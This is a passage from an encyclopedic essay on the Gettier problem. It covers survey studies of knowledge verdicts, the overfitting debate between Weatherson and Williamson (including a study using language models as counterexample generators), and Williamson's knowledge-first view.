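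Machery and Stich do not think that other philosophical verdicts are equally stable. For example, several studies have found that Americans and East Asians differ over who a name refers to. In a dispute with Joshua Knobe in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they argue that he relied on a selective sample of studies and that a wider sample shows significant variation between demographic groups.

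### Differences between Gettier cases

Even if cultures agree about Paul, people may not give the same verdict on every Gettier case. In *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), Machery, Stich and colleagues compared Paul's story with a version of Russell's stopped clock, in which Wanda reads the time from a clock at a train station. In two experiments with about 300 Americans each, these were the percentages who denied that the character knew:

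| Case | Plain question | Longer question |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, first experiment | 76% | 85% |
| Clock, first experiment | 35% | 63% |
| Hospital, second experiment | 74% | 80% |
| Clock, second experiment | 43% | 69% |

When asked the plain question, most people said that Paul does not know and that Wanda does. Their verdict on Wanda differs sharply from that of philosophers, who since Russell have treated the clock case as an obvious example of true belief without knowledge.

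Machery and colleagues call the difference in answers a framing effect, meaning that irrelevant details of a story change what people say. They say the two cases share everything that matters to philosophers, since each character has a true belief that rests on misleading evidence. But they also suggest an explanation on which a difference between the cases might be relevant. Paul's false belief that his wife is at the University Hospital is obvious, whereas Wanda's false belief that the clock works is easy to overlook. Someone who accepts Clark's ban on false lemmas would expect people to treat the cases differently if they noticed only Paul's false belief. On this explanation, people who say that Wanda knows may have overlooked hers.

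Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman reported in 2012 that non-philosophers credit people with knowledge in many Gettier cases. In one of their stories, Katie leaves a blue pen on a table and goes to shower. A burglar takes it and leaves an identical one, so her belief that there is a pen on the table is still true. Starmans and Friedman found that people generally allow knowledge when the belief began with authentic evidence, as Katie's did when she put down a real pen, and deny it when the evidence was only apparent, like the fake holiday photos. This would explain the verdict on Paul, whose evidence was about the wrong woman, but not the verdict on Wanda, since a stopped clock gives only apparent evidence of the time. Nagel and colleagues disputed the general finding in 2013, maintaining that non-philosophers are mostly unwilling to attribute knowledge in Gettier cases.

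Part of the disagreement may come from treating Gettier cases as a single category. Peter Blouw, Wesley Buckwalter and Turri classified them in 2017 according to what happens to the fact that makes the belief true. Henry, driving past the fake barns, sees a real one. The fakes threaten his belief, but the fact he detected still makes it true. Katie also detects the fact that makes her belief true, but a burglar's actions then replace that fact with a very similar one. Smith never detects the fact that makes his belief about the ten coins true, which is that he himself will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. A philosopher who counts all three as Gettier cases can expect the same verdict on each, but these differences may affect ordinary people's verdicts.

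Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw tested this in 2015 with a story much like Henry's. An ecologist in a national park sees a ground squirrel with red markings and records it. He doesn't know that prairie dogs with the same markings have started to invade the park. The researchers found no evidence that people attributed knowledge less often in this case than in a matched case without the prairie dogs. In their other experiments, people were much less likely to attribute knowledge when luck changed *why* a belief was true, whereas luck that merely threatened to make it false had little effect.

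In 2024, a large group of laboratories led by Braeden Hall published a replication with 4,724 participants in 19 regions of the world. Each participant judged both ordinary and Gettier cases, drawn from the squirrel story and two others. The laboratories estimated that people were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases, an effect the original experiment had missed. The effect varied with the story and was smallest for the squirrel, where it was about as large as in the original data. The original experiment was probably too small to detect an effect that weak.

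In 2014, David Colaço and colleagues found that people were less willing to attribute knowledge in fake-barn cases than in ordinary ones, but on the whole still attributed it. Adding more fake barns made no difference. Older people were less willing than younger ones to say that the driver knows he is seeing a barn, although Machery and colleagues note that nobody has replicated this result.

The verdict on Henry affects the choice between repairs. If Henry knows, his case no longer refutes simple reliabilism or the causal condition, and it becomes a counterexample to Pritchard's safety requirement. Sosa, who had always accepted that Henry knows, would no longer have to explain away the opposite verdict.

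### Differences in wording and order

The wording of the question also affected people's verdicts on Paul's story. In the 24-site study, when asked the plain question, a significant majority of people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and of the Bedouins, said that Paul knew. In the United Kingdom, the United States, Portugal, Brazil, China and South Korea, a significant majority said that he did not know. At the other sites, people were almost evenly divided or leaned slightly towards saying that he did not know. But when the same participants were asked the longer question, most of those in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that he only thought he knew.

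People sometimes use "know" to mean only that they feel certain, as when a disappointed gambler says she just knew her horse would win. They can also use it to describe how things look to a character in a story. The longer question gives them another way to say this, so it may be a better measure of what they think about knowledge. In the four-country study, about two thirds of the Bengali speakers answered the plain question by saying that the characters knew. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", does not always distinguish knowing from believing.

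The longer question may also push people towards the philosophers' answer, because the option "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know" suggests that the story contains a trick. This cannot be the whole explanation, since people rarely chose that option for a shopper looking at a red table in good light. However, the shopper's story contains no trick to find, so the wording could still affect answers to Gettier cases. Until someone separates these explanations, a figure such as "85% deny knowledge" should be reported with the exact question. The 2001 study used another wording, "really knows", which may have set a higher standard than "knows".

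The order of the stories seems to matter less. Some participants in *Gettier Was Framed!* first read about Emma, who tries on a necklace she justifiably but wrongly believes is diamond. On the plain question, 50% of them denied knowledge in the Gettier case that followed, compared with 62% of people who read the Gettier case first. On the longer question, the figures were 69% and 79%. Machery and colleagues suggest that Emma's mistake draws readers' attention to truth, so they give more weight to the belief being true in the next story. A story about ordinary knowledge did not have this effect.

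Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and they come from a single experiment with 298 people. An earlier experiment in four countries produced a much larger gap, but everyone in it read the hospital story first and the clock story after Emma's, so the order of the stories may have caused some or all of the gap.

### Whether the verdicts are evidence

Machery and colleagues conclude that we should suspend judgement about whether people in Gettier cases know. Most people who read Paul's story first say that he doesn't know, but most who read Wanda's story after Emma's say that she does. Nobody has shown which of these answers is mistaken. Machery and colleagues add that the same uncertainty probably affects many other cases that philosophers use.

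This conclusion is too strong for JTB, which a single counterexample can refute. Someone who is unsure about Wanda's case can suspend judgement on it and still rely on Paul's, on which most people agree in almost every country. The evidence is more damaging to the later repairs, because many of them depend on verdicts about particular, less typical cases. An epistemologist deciding whether to require safety needs a verdict on Henry's case, and people's agreement about Paul does not settle that case.

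Some philosophers argue that these surveys are irrelevant. Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), examined well-known thought experiments and denied that philosophers use intuitions as evidence in them. Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), argued that philosophers, including Gettier, support their verdicts with reasons. Gettier's reason in the first case was that the coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith never counted, make his belief true. If this is an argument, its strength depends little on how many people find the conclusion obvious.

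Experimentalists, including Colaço and Machery in *The Intuitive Is a Red Herring* (2017), reply that their challenge does not depend on any special notion of intuition. Machery and colleagues use "the Gettier intuition" to mean just the judgement that the person in a Gettier case does not know. If irrelevant features of a story affect such judgements, philosophers have reason to worry about the judgements, whether they are immediate or carefully considered.

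Deutsch is right that Gettier gave a reason for his verdict, but it supports the verdict only with a further premise, roughly that a belief is not knowledge if what makes it true has nothing to do with the person's grounds for it. Philosophers have struggled to state that premise correctly. Clark's version, which ruled out reasoning from false lemmas, failed in the case of Bill and the dress that wasn't scarlet, and Goldman's, which required a causal connection, failed to account for people's knowledge of arithmetic. Philosophers rejected both versions because of verdicts about who knows, so the arguments still rely indirectly on verdicts. An opponent of Gettier could also reject the premise and say that Smith knows.

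Someone who has noticed why Smith's belief is true is in a better position to judge whether it is knowledge than someone who has read the story once in a survey. This supports giving philosophers' verdicts more weight, but their training could also distort those verdicts. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that philosophy courses teach students to have the standard intuitions, or discourage students who don't have them. Starmans and Friedman later found striking differences over Gettier cases between philosophers and academics in other fields. Those differences could be a sign of expertise, but we would also expect them if the profession selects people who agree with the standard verdict.

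### Philosophers who reject the usual verdicts

Philosophers do not all agree either. Stephen Hetherington argued in the late 1990s that people in Gettier cases can have knowledge, although the lucky circumstance makes it poor knowledge. On his view, they come very close to not knowing, and epistemologists have confused this with actually not knowing.

In *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, Hetherington calls the orthodoxy that Gettier was right "Gettierism", and quotes David Lewis's remark that Gödel and Gettier may be the only people to have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory. He allows that Gettier's core conclusion may be correct, but argues that epistemologists have never understood *how* it is correct. He also separates "helpful" cases, such as the disguised dog, in which the odd circumstance helps make the belief true and justified, from "dangerous" ones, such as Henry's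 barn, in which it only threatens to prevent this.

His argument from the late 1990s is more convincing for dangerous cases. Henry sees a real barn in the normal way, so it is reasonable to say that he knows but could easily have failed to. The person looking at the disguised dog has no such connection to the sheep, and it is hard to see what it would mean to say that this person knows but nearly didn't. People in the surveys tend to divide the cases in a similar way, saying that Henry knows but not that Paul does, whose case is a helpful one.

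Philosophers sometimes disagree even about which verdict is standard. Hetherington reports that epistemologists usually deny that the witness in the Tom Grabit story knows who stole the library book. But Lehrer and Paxson, who came up with the story, thought that the witness does know.

Marques Segundo (2025), in *Contraexemplos à la Gettier*, rejects most Gettier cases on different grounds. He argues that Smith's belief is false, so the case is not one of justified *true* belief, rather than saying that Smith knows. He uses Keith Donnellan's distinction between two uses of a description. "The man who will get the job" can mean whoever gets the job, or it can refer to Jones. Marques Segundo thinks that Smith is using it to refer to Jones, which is why Smith would be surprised to get the job himself. On this reading, Smith believes that Jones, the man who will get the job, has ten coins in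 his pocket, and that is false.

Marques Segundo treats the other cases in much the same way. Someone who mistakes another bird in a tree for a vulture believes that there is a vulture *in that spot*, so a real vulture hidden behind that bird does not make the belief true. Likewise, Katie believes that the pen *she left* is on the table. He treats the Ford case differently because Smith explicitly forms an either-or belief. He compares Smith to a private detective who reports that either your friend is unfaithful or a certain football team will win the cup. You would take the detective to believe only that your friend is unfaithful, and he says that we should treat Smith the same way.

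Marques Segundo tests whether Smith has the general belief about the man who will get the job by asking whether Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins *but does not believe that Jones will get it*. The answer is no, but only because Smith does believe that Jones will get the job, so the test doesn't show that he lacks the general belief. He can hold both beliefs, as people do whenever they draw a general conclusion from a particular case. Gettier says explicitly that Smith sees the entailment and accepts the conclusion. A detective who reports odd either-or statements may be a poor communicator and still believe them.

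Marques Segundo accepts a case as a proper counterexample to JTB only if someone detects the relevant fact and a threat to the belief fails, as with Henry's barn. William Lycan rejects the usual verdict about those cases and suspects that Henry knows. If each were right about the cases he rejects, very few counterexamples to JTB would remain. But Marques Segundo's choice is awkward, because he keeps the cases in which people are most willing to attribute knowledge and gives up those in which they most often deny it.

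## Does each repair make the definition better?

Hetherington, Lycan and Marques Segundo each reject some of the usual verdicts, and at least a few of the dozens that epistemologists rely on are probably mistaken. A philosopher who amends a definition until it agrees with every verdict will build those mistakes into it. Scientists face the same problem when they fit a curve to measurements, where simple arithmetic shows what goes wrong.

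### A line and a curve through every point

A tap fills an empty tank at a steady 2 litres a minute. Someone who doesn't know the rate reads the gauge at the start and then once a minute, and writes down 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8 litres. The third reading is wrong, because the tank held 4 litres then.

The straight line that best fits these readings is y = 2x + 0.2, where x is the time in minutes and y the number of litres. It misses every one of them, the third by 0.8 litres and the others by 0.2. The curve

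y = 2x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4

passes exactly through all five. But for the next minute the line predicts 10.2 litres and the curve predicts 20, when the tank in fact holds 10.

One can repair the curve so that it passes through the new reading too:

y = 2x − x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)/12.

The repaired curve fits all six readings perfectly. For the sixth minute, the old curve predicted 57 litres and the repaired one predicts minus 3. A straight line fitted to the same six readings predicts 12.1 litres, and the right answer is 12.

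*Overfitting* means adjusting a theory to match every data point, errors included, which makes it describe new cases less accurately. The usual cause is too many *degrees of freedom*, which are roughly the adjustable quantities in a theory. A line has two, its slope and its height. The first curve belongs to a family with five. For any five readings, some curve in that family passes through all of them, so the first curve's perfect fit was not evidence that the readings were right. The line cannot bend to fit the bad reading, so that reading stands out.

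This all depends on the measurement being wrong. If the tank really had held 5 litres after two minutes, the line would have been wrong. So whether philosophers overfitted their definitions depends on whether some of the verdicts are false and on how freely philosophers could adjust the definitions.

### Weatherson's defence of a simple theory

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argued that a simple theory can be right even if it contradicts some verdicts about cases, and that the justified true belief (JTB) theory might be an example. He did not deny that Gettier's Smith *seems* not to know, but something can still seem true to people after they have learned that it is false.

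Philosophers already treat verdicts this way in ethics. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best overall results, which implies that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right. Most people feel that it would be wrong, which counts against utilitarianism, but few ethicists think this settles the matter at once. Epistemologists, by contrast, dropped dozens of the theories in Shope's survey because each clashed with a verdict about a particular case. Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake.

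Even verdicts about everyday words can be wrong. Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Calling it voluntary does sound odd. Paul Grice argued that this is because people only call an act voluntary when they have some reason to, usually a suspicion that the act was wrong. If Grice is right, scratching one's head is voluntary, and the word has a simpler meaning than Ryle supposed.

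Weatherson proposes four tests for a philosophical theory:

1. It should contradict few verdicts, especially strong ones about ordinary cases, and it should explain why people make the mistakes it attributes to them.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should analyse a theoretically important concept in terms of other important ones.
4. It should be simple.

JTB does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it does better than its rivals on the other three. The first test still matters. A theory on which S knows that p whenever S exists and p is true would be very simple, but it contradicts almost everyone's verdicts, so it is false.

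Weatherson relies on a theory of David Lewis's to explain why simplicity affects what a word means. On this theory, a word means whichever property best combines *naturalness* with fit to how people use the word. Naturalness is roughly how much the things that have the property really resemble one another. People once applied "fish" to whales, and if use alone fixed meaning, they would have been right. Weatherson holds that they said something false, because whales lack the most natural property that fits most of their usage. In the same way, "knows" could mean having a justified true belief even though speakers refuse to apply it to Smith.

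One might object that someone who starts saying that Smith knows has only changed the meaning of the word. Weatherson replies that a change in use changes the meaning only if the new use is closer to a different natural property. He takes the long failure to analyse knowledge as evidence that no natural property is very close to how people use "knows". JTB may then be the closest one, even for those who deny that Smith knows, so the failed repairs become an argument for the definition they were meant to replace.

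Knowledge might instead have no short definition, because its instances share only overlapping resemblances, as Wittgenstein thought games do. Weatherson answers with William Ramsey's observation that, if a concept works like that, it should be easier to find instances that lack one of the proposed conditions than things that meet them all without being instances. Weatherson says that virtually all the counterexamples in the literature on knowledge are cases that meet the proposed conditions without being knowledge. Gettier's two are, but "virtually all" is too strong for the counterexamples to the repairs. The professor who saw Tom Grabit steal the book, Nozick's grandmother and the man whose ice has melted all seem to know without meeting a condition that a philosopher had proposed.

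Weatherson's argument also depends on JTB's rivals being complicated. Lehrer and Paxson's definition is, but Goldman's causal condition in its simplest form is no longer than JTB, and neither is Sosa's later proposal that knowledge is apt belief. Both give the usual verdict on Smith. They may be less simple than they look, because "causes in an appropriate way" and "because of a competence" need explaining, but "justified" needs a good deal of explanation too. So a preference for simple theories counts against the longest repairs without clearly favouring JTB over the short ones.

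Weatherson ends with a more serious problem, which Peter Klein had raised with him in conversation. The justification and truth of a justified true belief may be connected, as when someone looks at a real sheep, or they may coincide by accident, as they do for Smith. If so, "justified true belief" groups together two rather different things, and JTB is not an especially natural theory. It would then have no advantage to outweigh the verdicts it contradicts. Weatherson finds this argument compelling, at least at first sight, and considers it a model of how to use a counterexample, because it identifies a fault in the theory besides its disagreement with a verdict. He doubts that many of the examples in Shope's book could be used this way. He says only that it is possible, "although perhaps not likely", that philosophers should keep JTB.

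### Williamson on heuristics and overfitting

The charge of overfitting comes from the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, who made it against several areas of philosophy in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). His argument about definitions of knowledge is in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft of the book's second chapter.

If scientists discarded a theory for good as soon as anyone reported an observation that conflicted with it, a single mistaken observation could make them reject the true theory. Williamson calls such a method *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, and he thinks that many philosophers treat counterexamples in much this way. The danger is real even if each verdict is very reliable. If epistemologists rely on 60 verdicts, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all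 60 are right is under 5%.

Taking more care may not help, because Williamson traces many errors to *heuristics*, quick ways of answering a question that usually give the right answer. One of his examples is the habit of ignoring small differences, which leads people to judge that taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. Someone who applies that judgement repeatedly will end up calling a single grain a heap, although each step seemed obviously right.

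Surveys of Gettier cases can show that people agree on a verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. People in many countries agree about Paul's case, so the result is repeatable. However, a heuristic that all humans share could lead them all to the same mistake, just as an instrument with a design fault gives the same wrong reading in every laboratory.

Williamson describes the search for a definition of knowledge as a classic case of overfitting. When a counterexample showed that a definition was too weak, philosophers added a condition with "and". When a counterexample showed that it was too strong, they weakened it with "or". Each change tended to create problems elsewhere. He compares this to ancient astronomers adding another circle to a planet's orbit whenever its observed position disagreed with their predictions.

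He also has an argument that does not depend on any verdict. An analysis of an everyday concept is supposed to capture something that ordinary people think with, and they apply the word "know" quickly and easily. Applying a definition as long as Lehrer and Paxson's is more like a lawyer's work on complicated legislation. It is hard to believe that anyone does this, even unconsciously, when they say the professor knows who took the book.

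That is a good argument against the longest definitions. The history of failed predictions is weaker evidence of overfitting, because a theory that is too simple also fails in new cases. Goldman's simple causal condition left very little to adjust, and it failed when applied to arithmetic. Zagzebski's recipe also explains a long run of failures without assuming that any verdict is false, and it can refute short definitions as well as long ones. Overfitting better explains what happened within one line of repairs, such as Lehrer and Paxson's, where each new clause fitted the latest case and had little to do with earlier clauses.

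### Was JTB the simple theory?

Someone who accepts all this might agree with Weatherson that philosophers should have stayed with JTB. Williamson disagrees. He thinks a defender of JTB would have to say which heuristic produces the verdict on Smith, show independently that people use it, show how it leads to that verdict, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief rather than to some relation closer to what the heuristic detects. He knows of no promising attempt at any of these. Weatherson in effect answers the last demand with Lewis's theory of meaning, but he has no comparable answer to the first three.

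Williamson goes further and claims that JTB was already overfitted. One of his reasons is that people constantly explain what animals and young children do by what they know, such as where the food is or where their mother went. Yet asking whether the animals or children are justified seems out of place. If justification were part of knowledge, it would be odd that people so easily talk about knowledge without mentioning justification.

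Simple formal models of belief give another reason. In these models, the propositions a person knows according to JTB are exactly those of the form "q or r", where q is true and the person justifiably believes r. If q is true, then "q or r" is true, and in these models anyone who justifiably believes r also justifiably believes "q or r". So every such proposition is a justified true belief. Conversely, any justified true belief p is equivalent to "p or p", which has the required form. In these models, then, everything a person knows according to JTB has the structure of Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, where one half makes the belief true and the other makes it justified.

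This supports Klein's suspicion that JTB joins two things that need not be related. Williamson grants that some of the assumptions may be unrealistic, such as the one about "or", but he doubts that a theory that gives such awkward results in simple conditions will do better in complicated ones. Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, is more cautious about his formal treatment of such cases. She points out that models this simple can isolate what matters in a problem, but can also leave out so much that it is unclear why anyone should find the remaining ideas plausible.

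Weatherson and Williamson therefore agree that philosophers trusted single verdicts too much, but disagree about whether this led them to reject the right definition. Weatherson thinks it may have. Williamson conjectures that no definition of the kind they were looking for is correct, and his own theory of knowledge does without one.

### Models, constants and parameters

If overfitting is the problem, one remedy is to accept a theory that fits less closely. In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, Williamson (2018) recommends that philosophers build simplified models more often, as biologists do. A standard model of foxes and rabbits treats their numbers as changing smoothly, so the rabbit population passes through 199.5 on its way from 200 to 199. Nobody thinks this refutes the model, which correctly predicts how the two populations rise and fall. Biologists give up a model when they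 have a better one, which should fix some of the old model's failures and keep its successes.

JTB seems respectable by this standard, since it classifies most ordinary cases correctly. McGinn defends the definition on similar grounds in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, arguing that it can be a good theory of knowledge without being immune to every conceivable counterexample. But JTB is then no longer an analysis, because it no longer applies to every possible case. A model that leaves out cases like Smith's does not explain what he lacks. Williamson does not want models everywhere, noting that logicians have found many informative laws without exceptions.

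It can also be hard to tell when a theory has too many degrees of freedom. Kit Fine raised this difficulty in defending a theory of meaning that gives separate accounts of what would make a sentence true and what would make it false. Fine links the two through a relation of exclusion between states, as when a patch's being red excludes its being green. Williamson sees a risk of overfitting in any such extra component. Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, answers that exclusion is a constant, like the speed of light, so nobody is free to change which states exclude which to suit the data. Williamson replies, in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, that theorists who do not yet know the value of a constant can still change their hypotheses about it whenever the data are awkward.

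Their dispute is about semantics, but the distinction is useful for definitions of knowledge. Clark's ban on inference from falsehoods leaves little to adjust, whereas defenders of safety can look at a new case before they decide how near a "nearby" world must be, or which other beliefs count as similar enough. So a short definition with a loose term may be easier to overfit than a longer one with exact terms. Williamson makes a similar point about curves. A wave has only three adjustable quantities, its height, frequency and phase, but it can match many different sets of readings if its peaks are close enough together.

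### Language models playing the counterexample game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) went beyond these arguments and measured whether definitions improve with repair, using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of philosophers. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeated. The instructions for revising ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

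In the larger experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. There were six chains of 50 rounds for each concept, 6,000 rounds in all. In the smaller experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 took both roles in six chains of ten rounds per concept, 1,200 rounds in all. Opus 4.5 also judged both experiments. It rated definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness, and decided whether each counterexample was valid, meaning that the definition misclassified the case.

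The mixed group's definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95. Their accuracy rating rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% for the original definitions to 9% in the last round. When Opus 4.5 played alone, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% were valid in the second half of its chains. Letting the models see the whole history of the chain made almost no difference.

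The first repairs seem to have helped, but most of the later ones answered unsound objections. This is like fitting a curve to readings when nine in ten are wrong. Some definitions also went back and forth. In the chains for *expert*, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, was added or removed about four times per chain.

The experiment's design made this growth more likely, because the second model had to revise the definition. A philosopher can instead reject the counterexample, as defenders of safety did with Comesaña's Halloween party. Repeating the experiment but letting the second model refuse to make a repair would show how much of the growth came from requiring revisions.

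To check the judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples from the early rounds of its own chains. On average they accepted 32% of them, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. But Opus 4.5 also accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a later definition, and four of the five people said it isn't a game. Because the judge was so much more lenient, Drucker and Mahowald suggest reading its percentages as upper limits.

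The five people did not agree very closely with each other either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of them scored between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus 4.5 scored 0.42 against their majority verdict. The raters had to decide both whether something is a game, for example, and whether the definition implies that it is, so they had more to disagree about than people surveyed on Gettier cases. Still, if trained philosophers often disagree about which counterexamples work, a method that requires a repair after each one will depend heavily on who is judging.

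The accuracy ratings are less reliable than the word counts. A single model gave them on a five-point scale, which might miss a small improvement, and nobody checked them against human ratings, although Drucker and Mahowald did this for the counterexamples. Newer models have also replaced all four in the study. In the first round, when both groups had the same definitions, Opus 4.5 found valid counterexamples much more often than the mixed group did, so a stronger model might keep the cycle productive for more rounds.

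Drucker and Mahowald believe that philosophers improve their analyses over long periods, and they cite work on causation as an example. But their experiment included no human chains, so they did not test whether people would do better than the models under the same rules.

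## Knowledge first and other ways of giving up the definition

Williamson had stopped looking for a definition of knowledge long before he accused other philosophers of overfitting. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he proposed leaving knowledge undefined and using it to explain belief, evidence and much else, a programme called *knowledge first*. Others had looked for different alternatives to defining knowledge. Edward Craig asked what people need the concept for, Hilary Kornblith wanted to study knowledge the way chemists study gold, and Mark Kaplan doubted that people need the concept to find things out.

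### Why expect no definition?

One of Williamson's reasons is the record of failed analyses. In *A State of Mind* (2000), the book's opening chapter, he writes that increasingly complex counterexamples had overturned increasingly complex analyses since 1963, as one would expect if there were no analysis to find. Philosophers had done no better with meaning and causation. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls finding this pattern "depressing" as a student, because the later definitions didn't seem to be getting closer to anything.

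Williamson also argues more generally that not every concept can have a definition. A definition explains one concept using others, so if those all had definitions too, the explanations would either go round in a circle or never end. He thinks "bachelor", the stock example of a word with a neat definition, is unusual.

Knowledge can still look like a special case. It entails truth and probably belief, so it is natural to think that something must be left over when we take these away. That thought lies behind the word "warrant". Williamson calls it a fallacy. Everything red is coloured, but if we ask what to add to "coloured" to get "red", the only answers use the word "red" again. In symbols, whenever F entails G,

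F ↔ G ∧ (G → F),

so there is always a remainder, but this one mentions F. Nor is a parent an ancestor who meets some further condition. If anything, the explanation runs the other way, since an ancestor is someone at the far end of a chain of parents.

These comparisons show that a concept can have necessary conditions without having an analysis. They don't show that knowledge is such a concept. Some concepts do divide neatly, as "equilateral triangle" divides into "triangle" and "having equal sides". So a good deal depends on the record of failure, and that is weaker evidence than it looks. Attempts at a definition will all fail if there is none, but they will also fail if there is one and nobody has hit on it. People talked about their ancestors for thousands of years before Gottlob Frege, in 1879, worked out how to define such chains exactly. (On his method, x is an ancestor of y if and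 only if x belongs to every class that contains y's parents and the parents of all its members.)

The failures were not independent either. Zagzebski's recipe produces counterexamples to many of the failed analyses, so their failures are little evidence about analyses that the recipe doesn't reach. Williamson's own later doubts about verdicts also apply to some of the refutations.

Williamson claims only that unanalysability should be the "working hypothesis". That seems fair, because someone who expects to find a definition of knowledge needs a reason to expect one, and the fact that knowledge entails truth and belief is not a reason.

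He adds that knowing matters to people, and that this would be hard to understand if the concept were as sprawling as later definitions such as Lehrer and Paxson's. This is an objection to long definitions but not to a short one such as Sosa's, since it is easy to see why people would care about being right through their own competence.

### Knowing as a state of mind

On the usual view, knowing is partly a state of mind and partly a fact about the world, because the belief is in the person's head but its truth depends on what is outside. Williamson claims that knowing is entirely a mental state, so that for any p there is some mental state that a person is in exactly when they know p. True belief is different, since there is no mental state that a person is in exactly when it is raining and they believe that it is.

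An obvious objection is that people can tell what state of mind they are in but can't always tell whether they know something. In Williamson's example, N.N. has not yet heard that Lincoln has been shot. He reasonably believes he knows that Lincoln is President, but he doesn't know it, because it is no longer true, and he can't discover that he doesn't. Williamson replies that many mental states are hidden in this way. A person may feel indifferent about a match and then learn from their disappointment that they had been hoping for the other result.

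One of Williamson's arguments against the standard analyses starts from the claim that knowing is a mental state. A concept built with "and" is purely mental only if each of its parts is. "True" is not a mental concept, so "justified true belief" is not purely mental, and neither is any longer definition that lists truth as a component. If "knows" is purely mental, it is a different concept from all of these. But a defender of analysis will deny that "knows" is purely mental. Williamson also grants that two different concepts can apply in exactly the same cases, so the argument doesn't rule out a correct set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

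Williamson gives a short description of knowing instead of an analysis. An attitude is *factive* if a person can have it only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining is factive because nobody can do it unless it is raining, whereas someone can fear that it is raining when it isn't. Williamson proposes that knowing is the *most general factive mental state*, meaning that anyone in a factive mental state towards p also knows p. For example, anyone who sees or remembers that it rained knows that it rained. He compares knowing to being coloured, the property a thing has if it is red, green or any other colour.

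English has many expressions for factive states. "She could feel that the bone was broken" implies that it was, and means roughly that she knew this by touch, whereas "She felt that the bone was broken" leaves open whether it was.

Critics have looked for cases where someone sees that something is true without knowing it. Suppose someone is looking at real rain but has good evidence that they are hallucinating, so they don't believe it is raining. Williamson says that this person sees the rain but does not see *that* it is raining. The distinction is real, since someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing it but can't see that she is playing chess.

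*Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?* (2021) sorts the recent attacks into two kinds. Some critics look for factive states that are not knowledge, and others look for factive states that Williamson must count as knowledge although the person lacks the corresponding belief. Williamson can answer many such cases, perhaps too many, by distinguishing between seeing that p and seeing only the situation. He can use this distinction whenever someone seems to see that p without knowing it, which makes his claim hard to test.

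### What knowledge is supposed to explain

Williamson stresses that lacking a definition does not make a concept important, since most concepts lack one. To put knowledge first, he has to show that it explains things that belief and justification cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that there is no very straightforward argument for the knowledge-first programme and that the case for it rests mostly on its successes.

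Williamson traces his first clue to work on telling things apart. Two rods are indiscriminable in length to someone if, for all that person knows, they are equally long. It follows that nobody can discriminate rods that really are equally long, though somebody might think they had, because nobody can know the falsehood that the rods differ. This would not follow if "knows" were replaced with "rationally believes", since one can rationally believe that equal rods differ. Williamson admits that "rational true belief" would restore the result, but he distrusts a definition in which truth has to be added separately. So the example shows that we need some factive notion here, but it shows less clearly that the notion has to be knowledge.

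In his book, Williamson argues that knowledge also explains action. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer makes him more likely to be caught. His persistence makes sense if he knew there was a diamond in the house. If he had only a true belief, it might have rested on a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, in which case he would have left when he didn't find it there. Knowledge is therefore often a better predictor of what people will do than true belief is. But stubbornness would also predict the burglar's persistence, and so would a true belief with several good sources. For the argument to work in general, Williamson has to show that no such substitute predicts action as well as knowledge does across a wide range of cases.

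His best-known thesis is that a person's *evidence* is exactly what they know. Suppose someone watches a film of balls being drawn from a bag and replaced, and every ball so far has been red. Before seeing the next draw, the viewer correctly infers that it was red too. This belief is justified and true, but the viewer doesn't know how the draw came out. The viewer's evidence conflicts with the false hypothesis that the first draw was black and all the rest were red, but not with the false hypothesis that the draws already seen were red and the next was black. If justified true beliefs counted as evidence, the evidence would conflict with both hypotheses.

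This account of evidence gives Williamson a reply to scepticism. A sceptic argues that you could be in the same mental state while a demon deceived you, so you don't know even when nobody is deceiving you. Williamson agrees that people in the same mental state have the same knowledge. But he says the sceptic has shown only that the deceived person could not tell the two situations apart. If knowing is a mental state, someone who is not deceived is in a different state from someone who is, and has more evidence. He warns that this will not help anyone who has already given up their ordinary beliefs, because philosophical treatments of scepticism are "better at prevention than at cure".

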